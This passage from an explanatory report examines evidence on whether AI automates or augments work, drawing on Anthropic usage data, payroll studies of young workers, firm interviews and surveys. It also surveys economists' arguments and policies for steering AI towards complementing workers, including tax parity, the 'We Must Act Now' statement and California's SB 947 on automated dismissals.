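| June 2026 | No overall figure in the main text | No overall figure in the main text | – | – |

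The last column covers businesses whose own software sends requests to Claude through an application programming interface (API). Automation dominates there, which Anthropic attributes to the way these requests are made. For example, when a program forwards customers' emails to Claude, nobody is present to discuss them with it. An employee may still check the replies before they go out, but the record of the request wouldn't show that.

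The consumer figures don't show a steady move towards automation. But they may miss some of it, because people have been moving their longer tasks to Claude Code and Cowork, two products in which Claude can work alone for hours. Anthropic says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

The June report also rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session that produced one.

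A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used models from the same family, Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, which would support Thinking Machines Lab's view that interfaces push people out of the work. But people choose which product to use, and someone who wants to hand over a whole article has a good reason to open Claude Code. Anthropic would have to assign people to products at random to separate the product's effect from the effect of that choice.

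People seem to stay more involved in better-paid work. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic sees this as closer to augmentation than to displacement. Peter McCrory, one of its economists, gave a possible reason in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), saying that human direction is more useful on the most complex tasks because Claude struggles most with them. If he is right, the extra turns make up for the model's weaknesses, and users would need fewer of them with a better model.

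The pattern is similar between countries. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that people in countries where Claude was less widely used were more likely to delegate whole tasks to it, even after allowing for differences in what they used it for, which suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't always lead people to delegate more.

### What the labels miss

A label describes one conversation and one user, so it can't show what happened to anyone else. Suppose a publisher's marketing manager used to pay a freelancer to write product descriptions, and now writes them herself over a dozen rounds with Claude. The freelancer would have lost the work, but the Index would count every conversation as augmentation.

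Delegating work to AI can also help a worker rather than replace them. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in Financial Express, describes a sales representative at Anthropic who used AI to build a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three or four hours. Claude presumably wrote nearly all the code, but the salesperson gained a tool and still did the selling. A developer lost work only if the company would otherwise have paid one to build the tool.

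The labels also apply to tasks, so Anthropic can't be sure what job the user has. A question about a contract may come from a lawyer, a landlord or a law student. Conversations about legal tasks can increase because lawyers are using Claude more or because clients are asking Claude instead of lawyers.

### The missing young workers

Payroll records can track the employment of people who don't appear in chat logs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks to particular firms. Employment of experienced workers had held steady. The changes were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks.

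An update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), extended the data to June 2026. It follows a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. To measure exposure, the researchers divided occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, as rated by GPT-4.

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young people in the exposed occupations at the start, 89 remained, compared with 110 if their number had grown as fast as in the other occupations, a shortfall of about 19 per cent.

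On the newer paper's measure, the shortfall rose from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The earlier paper's figure of 16 per cent is not directly comparable because the researchers changed their method.

Young workers fared worse mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Pay followed much the same trend in exposed occupations as in others, though the records cover only base salary, not bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

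The researchers also compared employment with how people used Claude for each occupation's tasks. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, after controlling for augmentation and overall use. The association weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 50. Augmentation had no clear association with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

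This is some of the best evidence that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters for jobs, even though the distinction has weaknesses when applied to individual conversations. It doesn't show that augmentation creates jobs in general, because only older workers seem to have gained from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces *codified knowledge*, which people learn from books and written procedures, and complements *tacit knowledge*, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. If this explanation is right, AI makes tacit knowledge more valuable while eliminating some of the jobs in which people acquire it.

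### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the decline. Other changes could have hurt young office workers in particular. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may have made it harder to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted their education.

The researchers tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth lagged behind, before and after adjustment. This measure differs slightly from the 19 per cent shortfall and uses a sample of firms going back to 2018.

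| Adjusted for | Lag in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost nothing here, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Remote work explains a little, though Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls, found that it explained much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a very similar method to their own records, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

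Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, halving the lag. With all three adjustments, the lag is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It is hard to know whether to adjust for education. If graduates are struggling because of something unrelated to AI, such as lost schooling, the smaller figure is better. But if AI is good at exactly what graduates learned in their degrees, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

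The pandemic also complicates the history. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came over more than three years after that, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

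The most serious doubt is whether the ADP sample represents the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the lag between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm, and its sample contains more of the exposed occupations. Small new companies may have hired some of the young people whom larger ones turned down. Both sources show a change in the same direction, but 19 per cent is not a safe estimate for the country as a whole.

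SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

### Why unemployment has not jumped

Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though it did see signs that firms were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. Hiring can fall without raising unemployment. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer isn't counted as unemployed in the official figures if she takes a job in a shop, or if she stays at university and isn't looking for work.

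The group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. If their jobs there had grown by 10 per cent instead of shrinking by 11, the age group would have had about 12 per cent more jobs, or less than 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. That loss is serious for the people concerned but barely shows in national statistics. Predictions of mass unemployment by mid-2026 were wrong. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 per cent.

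### Hiring fewer people instead of firing them

Interviews at companies have produced similar findings. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies, including law firms, hedge funds, dental practices and a trucking business. Only two companies had eliminated a role completely and put someone out of work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to install and support it. But about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they would have without it.

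Most of these companies left new posts unfilled as they grew. In Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), one interviewee described buying tokens from AI companies instead of hiring people. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that without it they would need, on average, four times as many employees. Some of these start-ups might not exist without AI, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of those jobs disappeared.

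Contractors did worst. Nine companies had cut back on outside developers, lawyers, customer-service staff or administrators, and one financial company had stopped using well over 100 contractors abroad. If a firm can describe a task precisely enough to send it overseas, it can often describe it to an AI too. American payroll data would miss most of these losses, because the contractors were never on the companies' payrolls.

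All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the economists chose them for variety, so the proportions don't apply to business in general. Nobody can check managers' guesses about how many people they would otherwise have hired. The findings are more useful for showing how firms adjust.

AI had expanded people's roles at several companies covered by the same interviews. The most valuable uses usually came with a reorganisation that made one person or a small team responsible for a whole process. Software developers, for example, began to help design products and talk to customers. Other workers moved to tasks that AI still did badly. These changes kept the people who stayed involved in the work, but also let the companies grow without adding as many employees.

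### Where people hold up the work

The most detailed figures on a single employer come from Anthropic's study of its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour of human work. The output of many jobs had risen, but by very different amounts. Financial Express gives the changes between December 2025 and May 2026.

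| Output per person | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Data queries per scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 times |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |
| Invoices per accounts employee | 1.4 times |

An engineer can finish a code change with little help, while a sale or a hire needs another person's agreement. This probably explains some of the difference. It doesn't explain invoices, because the number of invoices depends on how many bills suppliers send, however quickly the accounts department processes them.

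The table also compares unlike things. More code changes could mean smaller changes, as with Anthropic's earlier figures on lines of code. A fast-growing company would close more deals per salesperson even without AI. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet, and found that output rose sharply after adoption. But engineers may adopt agents just when they have a lot of suitable work.

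Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. A faster agent would therefore save little time. The 80 per cent figure may overstate the problem, since an agent also waits while its user is at lunch or busy with another agent. Even so, the waiting gives the company a strong incentive to require fewer approvals.

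Employees have responded by managing agents more. The share of sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything the agents produce, so they build tools to show them what the agents are doing.

Firms in the customer interviews also found that faster coding achieved little if code review, sales and strategic decisions didn't speed up too. One firm tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate. At other firms, experts were reluctant to help build systems that might replace them, which one interviewee compared to digging their own grave.

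When the pace of work depends on what people can do, those people can become more valuable. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise. But beginners have not benefited. Their share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent, even though total technical hiring kept growing. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

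Anthropic may be an early example of what other firms will do, but it is unusual because it has cheap access to its own models and a strong incentive to show that they work. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that people were taking on a wider range of work and getting more done, though some feared losing the technical competence they needed to supervise Claude.

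### What users want from AI

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users about their work and comparing their answers with how they used Claude. The results cover about 9,700 people. Anthropic asked them what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described working with AI, having a career that still mattered, or finding new kinds of job. Just over half also wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their work, and about a third hoped that people would share widely in the gains.

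These wishes are compatible, since a nurse can want a machine to fill in forms and still want to look after patients herself. It is therefore more useful to know which tasks people would give up than how much automation they want, and we can't learn that by asking people about their hopes for the whole economy.

The respondents were more worried about their junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, slightly below the proportion of American workers who normally think so. But more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs at over 60 per cent. That is much gloomier than the payroll data, in which young people mostly fail to get jobs rather than lose them, but in both cases the group affected is workers early in their careers.

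People who delegated more to Claude were also more optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. Fifty-seven per cent of all respondents believed that AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who delegated more were more likely to say so. In the payroll data, however, automation went with fewer jobs for young people. Both findings can be true, because the survey covers people who used Claude and chose what to delegate to it, while the payroll data also reflect people who were not hired because an employer gave the work to an AI.

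Enthusiasts may also delegate more. Anthropic found that accounting for how long people had used Claude.ai hardly changed the result, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. Heavy delegators were about as likely as everyone else to say they learned more with AI. Anthropic warns that people can lose skills without noticing, and the programmers who scored worse after using an assistant show why a test would be better than a self-report.

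The sample is a poor guide to workers in general. About 30 per cent of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women. After allowing for occupation, the proportion of sessions that were automated was about seven percentage points lower for women than for men. A more balanced sample might therefore contain people who want to keep more of the work themselves. It would also need to include people who don't use AI and people who have already lost work to it.

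### One lease in four kinds of record

Suppose the owner of a law practice used to have a junior draft leases. When the junior leaves, the owner does not advertise for a replacement and drafts the next lease with Claude over 13 rounds. The chat record would correctly show that a person took part in the drafting, but not that a second person used to be involved.

Payroll data from thousands of law practices like hers could show fewer young lawyers and stable salaries for older ones. That would be evidence about the value of human work, but it wouldn't show whether AI had replaced a junior or the owner could no longer afford one. An interviewer could ask her which it was. A survey of Claude users would include the owner, who might truthfully report that her skills had become more valuable, but it would leave out the graduate who didn't get the job.

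Human direction would be the hardest thing to find in these records. The owner typed every instruction, but Claude may have chosen the lease's break clause and rent review while she was thinking about something else. Anthropic's five-point autonomy scale comes closest to measuring human direction, since it rates how much Claude decided. Finding out how much the owner decided would still require asking her what was in the lease.

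## What pays developers and employers to replace people, and what could change it

When the owner of the law practice drafted her next lease with Claude instead of hiring another junior, she may have had reasons unrelated to the quality of the lease. She would owe payroll taxes on a junior's salary but not on a software subscription. She might also spend two years training the junior and then lose them to a competitor. Some economists argue that incentives like these lead companies to automate more than is good for society and that governments could change the incentives, while others doubt that governments know enough to try.

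### Why imitation is tempting

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate work. Technologists are drawn to copying human abilities partly because it makes a convenient research project. A professor has to find graduate students a problem that is new, useful and solvable. A task people can already do is clearly solvable and probably useful, but nobody can be sure of either for a task that no person or machine has ever done. Brynjolfsson proposes replacing the Turing test with benchmarks for tasks people could not do alone, though a machine that needs no human help can do well on those too.

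Managers like automation because labour is almost every company's largest cost, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. They can automate one task at a time without reorganising the business, then compare the results with the old method. Many investors also prefer companies that can grow without hiring.

Brynjolfsson thinks automating existing work is unambitious. He imagines that Daedalus, an inventor in Greek myth, had automated all the work people did 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Similarly, a bookshop with robot cashiers would have saved a little money, while Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

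These examples are good evidence that inventing things is worth more than making old things cheaply, but weaker evidence that people will do the inventing. Daedalus's machines could do only the work that Greeks already did, but a machine that could do research might also develop the medicine.

The trap in Brynjolfsson's title is that workers lose bargaining power. If a company can't make its product without what a worker knows, she can ask for better pay and a say in decisions. The company can't take that knowledge out of her head and sell it. Once the knowledge is in software, the company can own it, copy it and make the product without her.

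Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely. But people no longer needed for production would be in a weak position if those in control later decided to share less. He compares this to free trade. Economists proposed that countries trade freely and compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and did not pay the compensation.

### Governments that don't need workers

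*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines did the work and their owners paid the taxes, a government would lose less by ignoring everyone else. People could lose influence this way without any AI system seizing power.

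If taxes on wages and on what workers buy fell from 80 per cent of a government's revenue to 5 per cent, the government could wait out a long general strike that would once have been a serious threat.

One reply is that political power doesn't have to come from work. Most pensioners no longer do paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway has stayed a democracy while earning a great deal from oil. These cases show that political rights can survive without economic leverage. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs people to work. Neither case shows how secure those rights would be if almost everyone lost their economic leverage at once.

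### A worker and a program at the same price

Governments encourage automation most clearly through taxes. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms to do the same work.

Suppose an employee would do a job for $60,000 a year after tax, and a program that does it equally well costs $60,000 to supply. Suppose also that taxes add 25 per cent to the cost of the employee and 5 per cent to the cost of the program.

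| | Employee | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Tax | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost to the employer | $75,000 | $63,000 |

If an employee and a program each cost $60,000 before tax, and the tax is 25 per cent on the employee and 5 per cent on the program, the employer saves $12,000 by choosing the program, although it does no better work and uses just as many resources. The employer would still choose the program if it cost $71,000 before tax, because the total of $74,550 would be $450 less than the cost of the employee. Society would then spend an extra $11,000 on the job to save the firm $450. If both were taxed at 15 per cent, each would cost $69,000 at the original prices, and the employer would have no tax reason to prefer either.

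Brynjolfsson notes that the top US tax rates on income from labour and capital were equal in 1986. By 2021, the top federal rate was 37 per cent on labour income but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Investors can also defer the tax on their gains until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs may never pay it. But companies pay tax on their profits before shareholders receive anything, so the two rates don't directly compare the tax on using an employee with the tax on using a program.

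He also imagines two ventures that each use AI to make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second pays far less tax in total, but this is partly because it pays no wages, so there is less income to tax. The difference in tax rates is better evidence of bias than the difference in total tax.

Acemoglu and colleagues would tax hiring and training people at the same rate as equipment and software. Brynjolfsson thinks there is a case for taxing wages less than capital, for example by expanding the earned income tax credit, which supplements the pay of low earners. The main objection is that investment in equipment can make workers more productive, so taxing it may hold wages down. A well-known result in economics supports taxing capital less than labour for the long-run benefit of both, and Brynjolfsson acknowledges that his proposal does the opposite.

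A government that did not want to discourage useful equipment could cut taxes on wages and raise the money elsewhere. Unlike a tax on AI, this would not require separating uses that help people from uses that replace them, which is difficult because an accountant might learn a new skill with the same subscription her employer uses to replace her colleague.

Taxing employees and programs equally changes an employer's choice only when the two cost about the same. If a program cost $3,000 and an employee's wages were $60,000, the employer would choose the program even if the wages were free of tax. The government would have to tax the program at 1,900 per cent to make the costs equal.

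### A market as large as the wage bill

Wages also determine how much a developer could earn by replacing people. Suppose a company needs a fixed amount of accounting and pays its accountants $10 million a year to do it. A tool that lets them do the work in 10 per cent less time is worth at most $1 million a year to the company. A system that does all the work is worth up to $10 million a year, so its developer could charge ten times as much.

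Microsoft hopes to sell businesses its "professional-grade AGI", and one of Anthropic's customers spoke of buying tokens instead of hiring people. Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that talk of replacing humanity may appeal to corporate customers and investors "salivating over the dream of eliminating labor costs".

Developers won't necessarily collect the whole wage bill. If several of them sell equally good accounting systems, competition will push the price towards the cost of running one. If running one costs $500,000, the customer keeps most of the savings. A tool that helps accountants offer a valuable new service could earn more than their combined salaries, which limit what a company would pay to replace them. But the developer would have to convince the company that somebody would buy the new service, whereas the company already knows what it pays its accountants.

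A large customer with different priorities, such as government, could change what developers find profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest starting with health care and education. In 2023, US government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending. Public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. Government could, for example, set goals for tools that support teachers, or have its insurance programmes pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI.

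Governments have wage bills too, which weakens this remedy. A school district with a budget deficit has the same reason as a company to prefer software that lets it employ fewer teachers, unless the law or its voters require otherwise.

### When automation shrinks the total

Replacing workers can be profitable without being a market failure. If a machine does a job better with fewer resources, society may gain enough to compensate the worker who loses that job. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for cases where a company's incentives differ from society's interests.

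Their strongest example involves *rents*, which here means pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a woman makes goods worth $80 an hour. The company pays her $50 an hour because it depends on her specialised knowledge. In another job, her work would be worth only $30 an hour, and she would be paid that amount. A machine can make the $80 worth of goods for $40 an hour.

| Per hour | She keeps the job | The machine replaces her |
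|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | $30 | $40 |
| Her pay | $50 | $30 in another job |
| Total | $80 | $70 |

Suppose a company replaces a worker paid $50 with a machine that costs $40, and she can earn only $30 elsewhere. The company gains $10 and she loses $20, so together they are $10 worse off. The company finds the machine cheap because it compares the machine with her wage, but the relevant comparison for society is with the $30 of work she could do elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms direct automation towards tasks with high rents, where workers are paid more than they could earn elsewhere, and that this reduces workers' earnings.

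A union that wins higher pay but no say over technology therefore gives the employer more reason to automate. In the example, the company would keep the worker at $35 an hour because the machine costs $40. Acemoglu and colleagues add that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it, even when another technology would be more productive.

Brynjolfsson also argues that companies train too few people. He cites an estimate that they may need to spend nine dollars on intangible human capital for every dollar they spend on machine learning. But an employee can take new skills to a competitor, so the company that pays for the training may receive only part of the benefit. Workers often can't afford to train themselves. Public training or a subsidy for employers would address this shortfall directly.

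Developers also keep making automation software out of habit. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that leading AI companies have become good at making and selling it, and that start-ups copy them because they hope to sell products to the larger companies or be bought by them. Tools that need new skills take years to develop, and workers may resist learning to use them.

The delay matters more to investors who expect AGI soon. Suppose a tool for electricians costs $10 million to develop and earns $3 million a year, so it takes a little over three years to pay for itself. An investor who expects AGI to make the tool obsolete in two years won't fund it, even if that forecast is wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is distant and that society should prepare for several possible futures. Their advice is sensible under uncertainty, but a private investor would still need a subsidy or a guaranteed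 buyer to risk the $10 million.

### Nine policies

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways for governments to encourage pro-worker AI. The table shows the problem each would address and whose choices it would most likely change.

| Policy | Problem it would address | Whose choices it would mainly change |
|---|---|---|
| Use public spending to shape AI in health care and education | Developers expect buyers to want lower labour costs | Developers of products for those sectors |
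| Build AI expertise in government | Officials lack the knowledge to buy and regulate AI well | Public agencies |
| Fund research on collaboration between people and AI | Too little work on designs that support judgement and learning | Researchers |
| Award competitive prizes | Public contracts can protect weak ideas from competition | Start-ups |
| Equalise taxes on people and machines | Taxes make automation artificially cheap | Employers |
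| Enforce competition law | Start-ups build what dominant companies will buy | Start-ups and dominant developers |
| Give workers a voice | Workers have little influence over the tools employers use | Employers |
| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid use | Companies train AI on people's work without paying them | Developers |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Established professionals keep out newcomers who have better tools | Employers and newcomers |

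Most of the nine would change how employers use AI more than what a company such as OpenAI builds. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly write that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use technology. One of their examples is Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results. They guess that it is technically similar to Amazon's Flex app, which monitors delivery drivers and can dismiss them. They consider Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker because its designers meant it to support workers' independence, but they can't say whether employers would eventually find it more profitable to use it as Amazon uses Flex.

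A frontier developer could sell the same general model both to help workers and to replace them. If public hospitals paid only for tools that supported nurses, the developer would have a reason to build a better product for nurses around its model, but no reason to make the model less able to replace an accountant. A very large public buyer might influence the model itself, for example by requiring it to explain its advice well, but this would probably add to the model's abilities rather than limit them.

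Intellectual property law could affect frontier developers more directly, because they need examples of expert work. Acemoglu and colleagues object to employers using their own staff's performance to train a system that then replaces them. If workers owned the records of their work, they could refuse or demand payment. But an employer who could save $75,000 a year by replacing a worker might make a single payment of $50,000 for the records. The worker would be better off than under current rules but would still lose the job. Competitors could also train on the work of people who accepted less.

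Competition policy might give start-ups more freedom to sell tools that dominant companies dislike, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce automation. If customers want to cut their wage bills, ten competing developers might help them do so faster and more cheaply than two.

Public research grants are too small to change the direction of frontier AI research on their own. The US government invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues think that is enough to make a difference, but they concede that frontier research has moved to private companies, which hired nearly 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Grants could still produce methods for designing collaborative tools, and companies would then copy those methods.

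Prizes might work better than ordinary contracts because the government wouldn't have to specify the solution. China encourages fierce competition among the companies it subsidises, most of which eventually fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that so many public failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

The licensing proposal would help some workers and hurt others. A nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic tool could do more of what doctors do, if the rules allowed it. That would make better use of the nurse's skills but remove a protection that keeps doctors' expertise valuable.

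### The case against steering

Gans doesn't object to many of these policies individually, but he criticizes them as a "laundry list" with no clear connection to a market failure. Economists justify a pollution tax by identifying a cost that the polluter doesn't pay. Gans wants Acemoglu and colleagues to do the same for AI by identifying what the market fails to price, then choosing a policy that corrects it.

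The best reply is that they and Brynjolfsson have identified several such costs. A firm that automates to capture a worker's rent ignores part of her loss, and a firm that decides whether to train her ignores the benefit to her next employer. Brynjolfsson adds the harm to families and communities when people lose work. These arguments support taxes and training subsidies fairly directly. Gans's criticism is stronger against the rest of the list. Loosening licences, for example, might be good policy, but it corrects a restriction that long predates AI and doesn't clearly favour automation.

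*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that governments can't foresee what a technology will do to jobs. Cash machines seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and GPS helped make ride-hailing possible. An official who had tried to protect tellers or map-readers might have prevented work that nobody had yet imagined. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, the post argues that businesses are better able to identify good technologies because they have knowledge that central planners lack.

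Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that government already shapes technology on a large scale. After a 2009 law introduced payments for American hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalties for those that didn't, the share that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that public money can spread a technology, but it doesn't answer the harder part of the objection. The government could easily identify an electronic record, but it would have much more trouble knowing whether a new AI teaching assistant would lead schools to employ more teachers or fewer.

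AEI proposes investing in education and training, keeping markets competitive and strengthening safety nets. These ideas overlap with the proposals AEI criticises, since Brynjolfsson also wants more training and Acemoglu and colleagues want more competition. They disagree more about wages. The AEI post predicts that wages will eventually rise if AI makes workers more productive. That may well happen while people still do essential parts of the work, as bank tellers did after cash machines arrived, but it is much less certain if machines can do all of it.

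Smith objects in Noahpinion that society "simply can’t mandate the economic value of a technology before it exists". A regulator could order a company to build an assistant for lawyers, but couldn't ensure that clients with the same assistant would keep paying lawyers.

Brynjolfsson largely agrees that officials can't sort technologies in advance, so he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies. He compares these incentives to a carbon tax, which encourages cleaner energy without requiring the government to know which kind will succeed.

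The comparison works only if the government has something to measure. It can estimate a factory's carbon emissions, but it has no direct measure of how much a program augments its user. The closest substitute is wages. A government can make it cheaper to employ people without deciding whether their software is pro-worker, and let firms discover the best uses for it. This answers most of Smith's objection, but the aim is more modest, because a wage subsidy would reward a firm for keeping an employee whether she follows a program's instructions or uses her own expertise.

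### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers published a statement that called for steering AI but did not choose a method. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by its release, and nearly 2,000 had signed two days later. Fortune (2026) reports that the first signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

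Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints the four-sentence statement in full. The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It says large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards are both possible, and calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

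Axios attributes the broad agreement to the statement being short and vague, and the organisers' own views support this. Agrawal and Gans had earlier rejected the distinction between automation and augmentation as a guide to who benefits. In the announcement, Agrawal emphasised redesigning political and economic systems, while Brynjolfsson wanted to guide AI towards complementing people instead of imitating them. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but might have only a few years to adapt to AI. Agrawal and Brynjolfsson could both agree to the statement's last sentence because "steer" might refer to the technology or to the institutions around it.

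John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected both to acting urgently and to steering AI. He thought policymakers would act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine, and he thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu, who signed the statement, replied that AI already has a direction. According to Axios, he called the current focus on AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" in all but name.

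Acemoglu is right that leaving AI alone wouldn't make its development neutral, because existing taxes and investors' expectations already influence it. But that doesn't answer Cochrane's worry that new policies could make things worse. Korinek's point about time makes the problem harder for both, because if the transition takes only a few years, governments would have little time to learn from their mistakes and workers couldn't wait long for better policies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who also signed, argued for acting anyway on democratic grounds. AP's *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026) quotes him calling for "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces.

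### California's rule on firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a narrower measure that forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Before the signing, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it as the first such law in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

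If an employer relies mainly on a system's output, a human reviewer has to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as the employee's work, their personnel file or a manager's evaluation. If the reviewer finds the output misleading or can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

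The human check could become a formality, because the law doesn't define "primarily" and lets reviewers use the same data as the machine. A manager could look at the productivity figures that produced a low score and approve the dismissal without asking why they were low. The penalty is $500 per violation, and employees can't sue under the law themselves, according to McNerney's office. But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules.

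The law is also weaker than earlier proposals. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by McNerney in October 2025 because he considered it too broad. That bill also covered hiring and promotion, and HR Dive quotes Newsom as complaining that it required notices even for "the most innocuous tools". The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later removed workers' right to sue and their right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. They also dropped "deactivation", gig platforms' term for removing a driver, from employers' main duties.

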